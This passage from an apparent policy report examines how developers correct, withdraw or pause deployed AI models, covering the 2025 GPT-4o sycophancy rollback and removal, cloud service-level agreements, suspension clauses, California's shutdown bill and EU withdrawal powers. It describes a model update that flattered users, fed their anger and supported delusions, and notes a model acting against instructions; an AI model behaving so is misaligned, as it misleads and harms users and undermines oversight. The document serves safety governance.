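The paper's main remedy is for developers to agree on corrections with customers before anything goes wrong. Developers should state in contracts and in public that they may restrict a model, and should require customers to maintain backups, especially in critical infrastructure. Promises about uptime should allow for emergencies, so that a developer does not feel pressure to restore a dangerous model. The paper leaves open which common contract terms might interfere with corrections, which depends on the service agreements. It also acknowledges that a customer may agree to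 maintain a backup and then fail to build one that works.

The other recommendations are that developers set up dedicated response teams, share information with governments and competitors, and keep control of access, including when a partner holds the weights. Cloud companies could help by tracing a harmful model to whoever is running it and shutting the model down. Developers could reduce the financial cost by pooling their losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs.

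Partnership on AI took up parts of this approach in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), which it later expanded. The guidance advises developers to set criteria for restricting a model to fewer uses, suspending it for repairs or retiring it permanently. According to an article in Tech Policy Press (December 2024), the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all lacked clear, detailed plans for incidents after release.

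### April 2025: an over-flattering update

OpenAI had to correct a released model a few months later. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is the field's term for excessive flattery or agreement. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that the model also supported delusions.

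OpenAI had made several changes at once, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a new reward signal to reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

Before release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The standard test results looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI followed the users' feedback and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Under a rule like Toyota's, one doubtful tester could have held up the release.

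After the release, OpenAI spent two days watching how people used the model and reading their feedback. By Sunday the fault was clear. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users were due to follow later on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

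The correction therefore took about two days after OpenAI recognised the fault, and users had the faulty version for four or five days. That is quick for a service with 500 million weekly users (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*), but it would be slow if the model were helping someone to make a weapon. In that case OpenAI could refuse requests first and restore an older model later, but it did not need to try this in April.

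The episode supports the warning in *Deployment corrections* about small updates and its advice to contain a fault before repairing it fully. It counts against relying on customer satisfaction to detect faults. The limit in the Model D scenario works only if users dislike the faulty responses, but early users of the GPT-4o update approved of them.

OpenAI's follow-up was fairly thorough. The blogger Willison (2025) found its first statement "relatively thin" but compared the longer one of 2 May to a good report on a service outage. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block a release over bad behaviour even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It had released this update without an announcement, and it promised to announce small updates in future. However, OpenAI wrote the account itself, and O'Brien and colleagues had suggested that outsiders help check such reviews.

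### August 2025: GPT-4o leaves and returns

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on Thursday 7 August 2025, it removed eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. TechBriefly's *OpenAI to keep 4o model after user backlash* (2025) reported that the company wanted to make choosing a model simpler for its 700 million weekly users. Old conversations reopened in the closest version of GPT-5. ChatGPT users had no transition period, but API customers kept the old models (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). OpenAI had mentioned the removal only in passing during its launch broadcast, while demonstrating how GPT-5 could write a eulogy for the old models, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI backtracks on plan to mothball old AI models after user outcry*.

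Complaints soon filled a Reddit question-and-answer session with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and some subscribers cancelled (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). Some users said the change had broken their way of working. Others missed a model they had treated as a therapist or friend (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*).

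Altman reversed the decision within about a day, announcing around noon Pacific time on 8 August that Plus subscribers would get GPT-4o back. At first they had to turn on a setting to see it, but VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that by 12 August it was available by default on every paid plan. Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, he said it was a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people relied on.

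*Deployment corrections* correctly predicted that withdrawing a model would be difficult when users depended on it. But it focused mainly on businesses and critical services, and suggested that an announcement, an email and a website notice might be enough for individual subscribers. It also treated a substitute model as a way to reduce the disruption. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, the substitute was newer and generally more capable, but many people still objected because they valued GPT-4o's manner and its help with creative work.

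Some of that attachment was a safety concern. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Professor Casey Fiesler, cited by Willison, noted that suddenly losing a model could also hurt people who already relied on it for advice. Later in 2025 OpenAI tested a narrower measure. According to a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), ChatGPT could send individual messages on sensitive subjects to a different model, then return to the user's usual one. This left GPT-4o available for everything else, but OpenAI was still responding to "strong reactions" from users.

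The final withdrawal offers a rough comparison because OpenAI warned users this time. On 29 January 2026, it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later (OpenAI, 2026). Only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Business and education customers could keep it inside their customised assistants until 3 April (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). OpenAI went ahead even though a small group begged Altman to keep the model, Fortune (2026) reported. The notice probably helped, but it is hard to say how much because far fewer people were using GPT-4o by then.

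OpenAI was free to reverse its decision in August because it had not withdrawn GPT-4o on safety grounds. The episode shows how quickly paying customers can put pressure on a developer, but not whether OpenAI would have resisted them if restoring the model had put people at risk.

The two cases left much of the 2023 plan untested. Neither involved an attacker trying to get around the correction, or a night team with authority to shut down a model. OpenAI did not need competitors to restrict similar models. The April update concerned the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and API customers kept their models in August, so neither case showed what happens when hospitals or energy companies lose a model built into their software. OpenAI also had an acceptable model ready both times. In the Model D scenario, the developer suspects that its earlier models share the fault, so customers have no replacement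 until it has checked those models.

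## Service agreements: what customers are promised when a model is withdrawn

O'Brien and colleagues had advised developers to agree with customers in advance that the developer might need to restrict a model. By late 2026, the large providers' standard terms did this only partly. Providers sold guaranteed uptime and reserved capacity, and they published minimum notice periods for retiring old models. But most of their terms dealt with technical faults, customers who broke the rules, or the routine replacement of old models. Withdrawing a working model because it had become dangerous did not fit any of these cases well.

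Large customers can negotiate contracts of their own, which usually stay confidential. Everyone else gets the published terms.

### What counts as downtime

Providers promise uptime as a percentage of the month. In a 30-day month, 99.9% uptime allows 43.2 minutes of downtime, and 99.5% allows 3.6 hours. A 14-day stop within that month would reduce uptime to 53.3%.

A provider that misses its promise usually owes the customer a service credit, which is a reduction of the bill. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, publishes a full schedule for Bedrock, the service through which it sells access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) dates from 4 October 2023 and was still on the company's website in August 2026. For a 30-day month, its percentages work out as follows:

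| Monthly uptime | Downtime | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% or more | Up to 43.2 minutes | None |
| 99.0% to 99.9% | 43.2 minutes to 7.2 hours | 10% |
| 95.0% to 99.0% | 7.2 to 36 hours | 25% |
| Below 95.0% | More than 36 hours | 100% |

The credit is a percentage of what the customer paid for Bedrock that month in the affected region. AWS normally takes it off future bills. To receive it, the customer must file a claim within about two months and supply logs of the failed requests. Unless another agreement provides otherwise, the customer has no further remedy.

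The definition of downtime matters more than the percentages. AWS divides the month into five-minute intervals and calculates the share of the customer's requests in each one that failed with error code 500, the general code for a server fault. A request to a withdrawn model may well return a different code. Anthropic's API, for example, returns a 404 ("not found") for a retired model, according to *Model deprecations*. If Bedrock did the same, a two-week withdrawal would count as no downtime. The AWS calculation also covers only models that are "available on Amazon Bedrock", and AWS could argue that a withdrawn model is not.

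Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud service. According to Redress Compliance, a consultancy, Microsoft promises 99.9% uptime there and gives credits of 10%, 25% and 100% at the same thresholds as AWS. Another Redress Compliance page, *Azure OpenAI SLA and support*, lists credits of 10% to 25%, so a customer counting on a 100% credit would need to check its own contract.

OpenAI charges extra for stronger promises. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers*, as published in July 2026, offers 99.9% uptime to Enterprise customers who buy capacity in advance, measured in tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per minute. One unit of GPT-5.5 provides 50,000 tokens a minute for $750 a day, with a 30-day minimum that costs $22,500. For models from GPT-5.6 onwards, OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* (November 2026) lets customers reserve a dollar amount of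 use per minute instead. In November 2025, AWS began selling capacity reservations of one or three months, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025) set a target of 99.5% uptime for responses.

Reserved capacity protects a customer when demand is high. But OpenAI ties each reservation to a specific model, so the reservation is of little use if OpenAI withdraws that model.

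Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, in the undated version online on 23 November 2026, contain no uptime promise. Anthropic sells the service "as available" and disclaims any warranty that access will be uninterrupted. The term "service credits" can mislead readers comparing these documents, because OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) use it mainly for a prepaid balance, not compensation for downtime.

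### A 14-day stop at $100,000 a month

Tarn Mutual, an invented insurer, sorts its claims with a single model on Bedrock. It pays a fixed $100,000 a month for reserved capacity. The model's developer finds a serious danger, and AWS withdraws the model for 14 days of a 30-day month.

Suppose first that all of Tarn's failed requests count as downtime. Uptime is then 53.3%, and Tarn gets a 100% credit, which takes $100,000 off later bills. If Tarn paid by use, it would owe only about $53,300 for the 16 working days, and its credit would fall to the same amount.

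Tarn qualifies for the full credit after 36 hours, and the remaining twelve and a half days add nothing to it. After that, the credit gives AWS no financial reason to restore the service sooner, unless the stop runs into the next month. If the same 14 days were split evenly between two 30-day months, uptime would be 76.7% in each, and Tarn would earn two full credits, worth $200,000.

The agreement excludes downtime that arises from AWS suspending a customer's right to use Bedrock, from factors beyond AWS's reasonable control, or from underlying software that makes a model inoperable. If AWS applies one of these exclusions to the stop, Tarn's credit is $0. Tarn would still owe $100,000 for the reserved capacity, unless its contract says otherwise.

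The agreement does not settle which calculation is right. The suspension exclusion concerns a customer's right to use Bedrock, which is different from withdrawing one model from every customer. AWS would have a better argument that the developer's decision was outside its control. Although the effect on Tarn's claims department is the same in either case, $100,000 depends on how the parties classify the stop.

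Oddly, customers who have prepared well enough to switch providers quickly get smaller credits, because AWS counts any interval without requests as fully available. If Tarn moves all its claims to another provider after one hour and sends nothing more to Bedrock, its uptime for the month is 99.86%, and its credit falls to $10,000. If it moves within 40 minutes, it gets no credit. Tarn would also lose less business by moving quickly, but it would be paying for two services for most of a fortnight.

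### When a provider may suspend a customer

A suspension clause lets a provider stop the service under stated conditions. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an undated text that came before its 2025 agreement, allowed the company to suspend or end access to prevent a security risk or any "other credible risk of harm or liability" to itself, its services or anyone else. The clause covered a dangerous model even if the customer had done nothing wrong.

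The May 2025 version is narrower. OpenAI may limit or suspend access if the law requires it, if the customer breaks the rules, or if this is necessary to deal with a "Security Emergency", defined as use of the service by the customer or its users that could reasonably lead to a security risk, harm or liability. OpenAI must try to keep the suspension narrow and restore access promptly once the customer has resolved the problem.

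That procedure works for a stolen account or a customer running a scam, but it suits a dangerous model badly because the customer has nothing to resolve. OpenAI could argue that any use of such a model might cause harm, but it would then have to treat the use by each of thousands of blameless customers as a security emergency. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, records that a newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, so a customer signing now would need to check whether the definition has changed.

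The 2025 text gives OpenAI a simpler option, which fits the removal of a dangerous function much better than the emergency clause does. OpenAI may update its services, but it must notify the customer if an update materially reduces what the services can do. The customer then has five business days to decide to leave, with 30 days' written notice. Leaving may be expensive, because any unpaid part of a minimum purchase commitment falls due at once when the agreement ends, unless the customer ended it "for cause". It is unclear whether leaving over a lost function qualifies.

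Anthropic may suspend all or part of its service if it reasonably believes that there is "a risk to or attack on any of the Services", or that the customer is breaking certain rules. It may also do so if the law prohibits the service, if providing it would become materially more expensive, or if a supplier cuts off something Anthropic needs. The first ground most naturally describes a danger to the service, such as hacking, and does not clearly cover harm the service could do to others, such as a model helping strangers attack a power station.

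This uncertainty exposes Anthropic to little financial risk. Its terms exclude liability for losses from a suspension and let it end the whole contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. For other claims, damages generally cannot exceed the previous 12 months' fees, and they exclude lost profits and the cost of a replacement service. OpenAI's 2025 agreement has a similar cap, with exceptions that include gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

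Both companies also excuse failures caused by events beyond their reasonable control, and OpenAI's list of such events includes government action. A developer that stops on a government's orders is therefore better protected than one that stops on its own judgement, which gives developers a small incentive to wait for an order.

### Notice before a model retires

Developers retire models routinely, mostly to free up computing capacity for new ones. Customers need time to test the replacement, because a prompt that works well with one model may not with another. OpenAI's retirement policy, as it stood in November 2026, and Anthropic's page of December 2026 both give minimum notice periods. AWS's *Model lifecycle* also gives them for models that Bedrock added from 7 September 2026, and its *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* does so for older ones. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company that resells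 models, has its own schedule.

| Where the customer buys the model | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | 6 months, or 3 months for specialised variants and image models. Previews may get only 2 weeks |
| Anthropic's API | 60 days |
| Bedrock, newer models | 6 months for most, 45 days for others |
| Bedrock, older models | 6 months |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days, which it may adjust to match the developer's schedule |

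Some models on Azure have a retirement date but no earlier deprecation period, according to a copy of Microsoft's *Model retirements* from April 2026.

OpenAI's notice periods apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". This is one of the few places in the published terms where a provider openly reserves the right to remove a model early on safety grounds. The exception does not specify how much faster the timeline may be, who decides, or whether the customer gets anything in return. Anthropic's page has no such exception, so in an emergency Anthropic would presumably rely on its suspension clause.

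Notice periods have not grown with customers' dependence on the models. Anthropic gave between 62 and 189 days' notice for the retirements it announced in 2025, but only 60 to 62 days for those it announced in 2026 up to early December. It now also publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model, usually a year or more after launch, which gives customers more warning than the formal notice alone. OpenAI gave the full six months' notice for GPT-5. But on 14 October 2026 it gave only three months' notice that API access to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which appear to be ordinary generally available models, would end on 14 January 2027. OpenAI cited no safety reason on the page announcing this, and a user on its developer forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice".

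A commercial dispute can also end access. On 28 August 2026, after SpaceX had bought Cursor, the maker of an AI tool for programmers, OpenAI announced that it intended to cut off Cursor's access to its models. It proposed a date of 12 November, which gave Cursor 76 days' notice. That is longer than Anthropic's minimum notice for retiring a model and about five times the notice OpenAI gave users before removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February.

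OpenAI could give Cursor 76 days before the cutoff because nothing dangerous would happen in the meantime. The cutoff covered all of OpenAI's models but affected only Cursor, whereas a safety withdrawal typically removes a single model for every customer, perhaps within the hour. The two can still look alike to outsiders, so a company that depends on a competitor's models has reason to ask for evidence when that competitor cites safety as the reason for cutting off access.

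### Slower service and weaker substitutes

A provider can also make a service worse without shutting it down, for example by throttling it, which means refusing requests above a certain rate, normally with error code 429. Throttling rarely breaks an uptime promise. According to Redress Compliance, Azure counts as available even when it refuses most of a customer's calls this way. AWS counts only code 500 against uptime, so a 429 would not lower uptime on Bedrock either.

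Throttling could still breach a more specific promise. OpenAI's 2025 agreement gives a customer's order form priority over the general terms, so a customer whose order form guarantees a certain volume has a fair claim if OpenAI cuts it. Scale Tier also promises speed, which for GPT-5.5 means more than 50 tokens a second 99% of the time. But OpenAI makes no such promise for GPT-6 Astra in its faster, more expensive service, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* of November 2026. This leaves OpenAI freer to slow down GPT-6 Astra, which it has placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity, than to slow down its older models.

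A customer that requests one OpenAI model by name and silently receives a weaker one could reasonably claim a breach, because OpenAI's 2025 agreement promises that the service will materially match its documentation. If OpenAI announces the change and updates the documentation, the claim is weaker, and the customer may only have the right to leave. Scale Tier customers have the strongest case, because they have paid for one specific version. Anthropic's terms disclaim nearly all warranties, so a claim against Anthropic would be difficult.

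The customer also has to notice the change. OpenAI sometimes moves requests from the fast tier to the standard one when traffic rises too quickly, so its API reports which service tier handled each request. OpenAI acknowledges that this label alone does not show whether a request was moved, or why. A customer would need a clearer record to notice that a provider had replaced a model.

When a model is withdrawn, some customers are better off receiving an error than a substitute model's answers. A bank may have checked the original model for bias in lending decisions but not its replacement, and many plausible but worse answers can do more damage than an hour without any. For a company that summarises meetings, an automatic fallback is more useful. Providers could let customers choose between the two in advance.

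### From the developer to the end user

Many people who depend on a frontier model have no contract with its developer. The developer supplies a cloud company, which sells access to a software company, which builds an application for its own customers. Each company has its own terms, and the cloud and software companies can give notice of a withdrawal only after their suppliers tell them.

Arrangements for the same model can differ between platforms. Anthropic operates Claude on Microsoft's Foundry platform and on one of two versions of the service on Google Cloud. Google operates the other version and AWS operates Bedrock, and each sets its own retirement dates for Claude. AWS notes, however, that Bedrock follows OpenAI's dates for GPT-6.1 Sol. Some customers have two contracts. In March 2024, Anthropic published separate terms for businesses that used Claude through Google's Vertex service,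 which made them customers of both companies (Anthropic, 2024). US government agencies can order Claude from the reseller Carahsoft while accepting terms of use with Anthropic.

It does little harm if the developer and the cloud companies that resell an old model retire it on different dates. In a safety withdrawal, a gap between those dates could defeat the purpose, because an attacker who loses access through the developer's API could open an account with a cloud company that still offers the model. The developer therefore needs a contractual right to make every reseller stop offering the model immediately, and a technical contact at each one who can shut off access even at night.

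People who use a model through another company's software can learn of its retirement from that company. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of its automation software that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date unless they chose another model. Anthropic had announced the retirement on 14 April, so Make could warn its users in time. In an emergency, many end users would first learn of the withdrawal from an error message.

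Customers further down the chain are even less likely to receive compensation than notice. A software company might pay $100,000 a month for model access, charge its own customers $400,000 for the finished product, and copy the AWS credit schedule into its contracts. If a 14-day stop counts as downtime under both its supplier's contract and its own, the company owes $400,000 in credits and gets $100,000 back. If its supplier treats the stop as a suspension but its own contracts have no such exclusion, it owes $400,000 and gets nothing. The company is safest if it copies its supplier's exclusions as well, but that leaves the end user with the loss.

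### Exit plans

Banks and some other regulated businesses must prepare for losing a supplier. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial companies to have an exit strategy for technology services that support critical or important functions. The strategy must take account of the supplier's failure, a decline in quality and the end of the contract. Companies must also document and test their exit plans and identify alternatives. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks and insurers to plan for both an orderly exit from important outsourcing arrangements and a "stressed exit", such as after a supplier's failure.

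The EU act also requires contracts for these functions to include a transition period in which the supplier continues to provide the service. This requirement is hard to reconcile with withdrawing a model for safety reasons, because a developer cannot keep a dangerous model running for months to fulfill a bank's contract. The bank, however, cannot agree to terms that let its supplier stop the service without warning. A fallback model might satisfy both parties if the contract specifies a function, such as sorting claims to a stated accuracy, rather than a particular model.

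Backup plans that work for an ordinary outage may fail when a model is withdrawn. A company that buys Claude from both Anthropic and AWS is well prepared for a data centre failure, but it would lose access through both if the problem were in Claude itself. An older model from the same developer may share the fault, so a backup from another developer is safer.

A backup model also needs regular use. On Bedrock, existing customers may lose access to a model awaiting retirement if they don't use it for 15 days, so an idle backup may be unavailable when the company needs it. Sending it a few real requests every day keeps access open and shows whether its answers are still good enough.

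Even a tested backup can run short of capacity when thousands of companies switch at once. OpenAI may send some requests from its fast service to its standard service when a customer's traffic rises too quickly and performance is suffering, so it advises customers of the fast service to move traffic to a new model over a few hours. A company can reserve capacity with a second provider, but must pay for it every month. At the July 2026 price of GPT-5.5, one idle unit would cost $273,750 a year. Many businesses will sensibly reserve only enough for their most urgent work and let the rest wait.

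### A contract written for safety pauses

Customers have good reasons to distrust a broad right to suspend access. A provider that is short of chips, or wants to move customers to a more expensive model, could call the suspension a safety measure. Anthropic's clause already lists rising costs as a ground for suspension, alongside attacks on its service. Customers who cannot predict when a model might be suspended may also avoid using it for important work, or choose a less careful supplier that makes firmer promises.

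If the provider has only a narrow right to withdraw a model, however, staff who discover a danger at night may wait for a lawyer to confirm that the contract allows them to act. If every customer is entitled to a full month's credit after 36 hours without service, the finance department will also want a say in the decision.

The published terms suggest that this second worry is less serious than it sounds for standard customers. Credits cannot exceed the bill, the terms generally exclude lost profits, and Anthropic does not promise standard customers any level of uptime. The stronger deterrents to stopping are losing customers for good and whatever terms large buyers have negotiated in private. Under the published terms, a stop costs the developer fairly little but is very hard for customers to plan for. A better contract would let the developer act quickly on a wide range of dangers, but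 limit how long it can go without giving evidence and stop it from charging for a service it is not providing.

Larkfield, the invented developer that paused its own training run, might agree the following terms with Tarn Mutual.

| Term | What Larkfield and Tarn agree |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Larkfield has written evidence that the model has crossed a capability threshold, has caused harm or tried to, or has lost a required safeguard. Cost, capacity and competition do not count |
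| Decider | The safety lead on duty can order a stop for up to 72 hours. After that, only the chief executive can extend it, and an outside reviewer sees the evidence |
| Scope | Larkfield uses the narrowest restriction that contains the danger, and applies it through every reseller |
| Notice | In an emergency Larkfield can stop at once, but must explain why within 24 hours. Otherwise it gives 14 days |
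| Fallback model | Tarn tests a named model from another developer every three months, and chooses whether its requests switch automatically or return an error |
| Protected users | Listed emergency services keep limited, monitored access, unless the danger comes from the model's own conduct |
| Credits | Tarn pays nothing for the model on days when it cannot use it, whatever the reason. Any minimum purchase shrinks in proportion |
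| Restart | Larkfield publishes its restart conditions within a week and reports on them weekly. Tarn may leave without penalty after 30 days |

Unlike most existing clauses, the trigger covers dangers from the model as well as dangers to the service. It relies on Larkfield's own evidence, so without an outside reviewer, Tarn would have to trust the company that is refusing to serve it. The reviewer comes in only after the stop, because waiting for a second opinion could be worse than a three-day false alarm.

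The hardest term to get right is the exemption that lets protected users keep access when a model is withdrawn. An ambulance service may have a strong claim to one, but attackers can target exempt accounts, and no exemption is safe if the model itself acts against instructions. Protected users therefore need the best fallback, and they should test it before they are exempted.

Larkfield gives customers the same credit for a safety stop as for a broken server. If safety stops were exempt, Larkfield could save money by describing an ordinary outage as a safety measure. It would have a reason to leave a suspect model running if safety stops required a larger credit. The credit grows with each day of the outage rather than jumping to a full month's fees after 36 hours and staying there.

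If the stop lasted 14 days in a 30-day month, Tarn would pay Larkfield $53,333 instead of the usual $100,000. If the other developer's model cost half as much per day, Tarn would spend another $23,333 on it, for a total of $76,667. Under the AWS schedule, Tarn would have paid either nothing or the full $100,000 for the withdrawn model, plus the cost of a replacement.

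## 2024 to mid-2026: laws and compute controls that could force a stop

A contract can allow a developer to withdraw a dangerous model, but only a government can force an unwilling developer to do so, either directly or through the companies that supply the developer's chips and data centres. In 2024 California came close to requiring a shutdown switch for large models, and in August 2026 the European Union gained the power to take models off its market. Most other ways of forcing a stop had not been put into practice.

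### California's shutdown duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers, before they started training a large model, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations (arithmetic steps, such as multiplications) at a cost of over $100 million. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill met vocal opposition from Silicon Valley, Fortune (2024) reported. The Assembly still passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings.

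A full shutdown meant ceasing to train a covered model and ceasing to run the model and all its derivatives that the developer controlled. Derivatives included unmodified copies, versions combined with other software, and many fine-tuned versions, which have been trained further on new data. The definition therefore applied to internal deployment as well as sales to customers. It did not require the developer to delete the weights.

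The bill required developers to be able to fully shut down their models but let them decide when to do so. Each developer had to write a safety protocol detailing the conditions for a full shutdown, and follow it. No state official could order a shutdown directly, though the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction. The largest penalties applied to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million if the compute cost $100 million.

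Under the bill, developers could not release a model, or use it for ordinary work, if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The ban exempted training and reasonable evaluation, so a developer could have judged its model too dangerous to use and kept training it, as long as it took reasonable care over security and the bill's other requirements.

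The bill required a developer shutting down a model to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. It did not require advance notice, a fallback model, or continued access for hospitals and power companies. But a developer can hardly weigh that risk in an emergency without knowing which customers run power grids, so complying properly would have meant finding out beforehand, often through resellers.

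Developers of open-weight models had the more basic objection that a duty to shut down every copy, including those already downloaded, would amount to a ban on publishing large models. In a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, warned lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models". Wiener accepted amendments that limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control. The final text also made a company responsible for its fine-tuned version of somebody else's model if it spent more than $10 million and about 3 × 10^25 operations on the fine-tuning.

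The amendments made it possible to comply with the shutdown duty, but they also excluded published copies from it. They did not fully resolve Meta's objection either. A developer still had to take reasonable care that derivatives of its model, including copies on other people's computers, would not cause critical harm, so publishing the weights of a very capable model would have remained a legal risk.

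### Disclosure instead of shutdown

The state laws that followed did not require developers to be able to shut down their models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and in effect from January 2027, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. The version that New York's legislature first passed would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version does not contain that ban.

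Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives the state power to halt training. SB 53 may still give some legal force to a voluntary promise to pause, because a developer that publishes such a promise in its framework and then ignores it risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though this is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run. The developer also writes the framework and may change it if it publishes the new version with its reasons, so the law gives cautious companies a mild incentive to promise less.

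### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act goes further. Its rules apply to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as the European Commission explains. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Under the official text, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may ask a provider to:

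- comply with its general duties, such as documenting the model;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

A systemic risk is a danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers products that customers already have. The two have much the same effect on a model that runs on the developer's own servers. A recall would have little effect on weights that have already been published.

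A case would normally build up slowly. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, first requests information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that if the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also bring in independent experts. It may then open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission makes binding.

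The dialogue is optional, and Article 93 requires a prior evaluation only for a request to reduce a systemic risk. On a literal reading, the Commission could ask for a withdrawal without an evaluation if this was "necessary and appropriate", although the provider would probably challenge that in court. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a recital (an explanatory passage of the Act) that gives providers the procedural rights in an existing EU regulation on product checks. Under that regulation, a company normally has at least ten working days to respond before the authority acts, but an urgent danger can justify acting sooner.

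A provider that refuses any of these measures, which Article 93 calls "requests", risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. That should persuade most companies to comply, though one that expected to earn far more from the model in Europe might pay the fine instead.

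The provision for withdrawing or recalling a model concerns the EU market and does not mention training. A developer could remove its model from Europe while continuing to train it, sell it elsewhere and use it internally. To stop a training run, regulators would have to use their power to demand risk reduction, and a developer could argue that this power does not cover stopping a training run.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers training more clearly. Developers that sign it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must take appropriate measures, such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and assess the risks again. This is close to a promise to pause, but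 signing is voluntary, and each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, as it does in its own safety framework.

The Commission began to use its new powers within a month. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

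On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) noted that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over specific incidents. The Commission does not appear to have issued any such order by early December 2026. It may struggle to prepare one quickly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect.

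### A licence to train

Under all these laws, a developer can start a training run without anyone's approval. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an American system in which a regulator would approve large runs in advance and could stop them partway. It adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying new types of aircraft. An invented agency, the Federal AI Administration, would oversee any model that a developer planned to train with more than 10^26 operations.

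Before training, the developer would apply for authorisation. It would describe the model, its training schedule, the safety measures and the security of the data centres. It would also forecast the model's test results at successive checkpoints, with a tolerance range around each forecast, and the agency would check whether the reasoning was sound. For the largest projects, a board of agency officials and independent experts would make the decisions.

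During the run, the developer would test each checkpoint and compare the result with its forecast. If the result fell outside the forecast range, the developer would have to revise its later forecasts. If the revised forecasts pointed to a much more capable model, it would have to strengthen its security and other safeguards. The board could forcibly pause the run in extreme cases, for example if the model matched the best existing models a third of the way through training and seemed likely to improve much further. It could also pause a run that would not have received authorisation had the new forecasts been known at the start.

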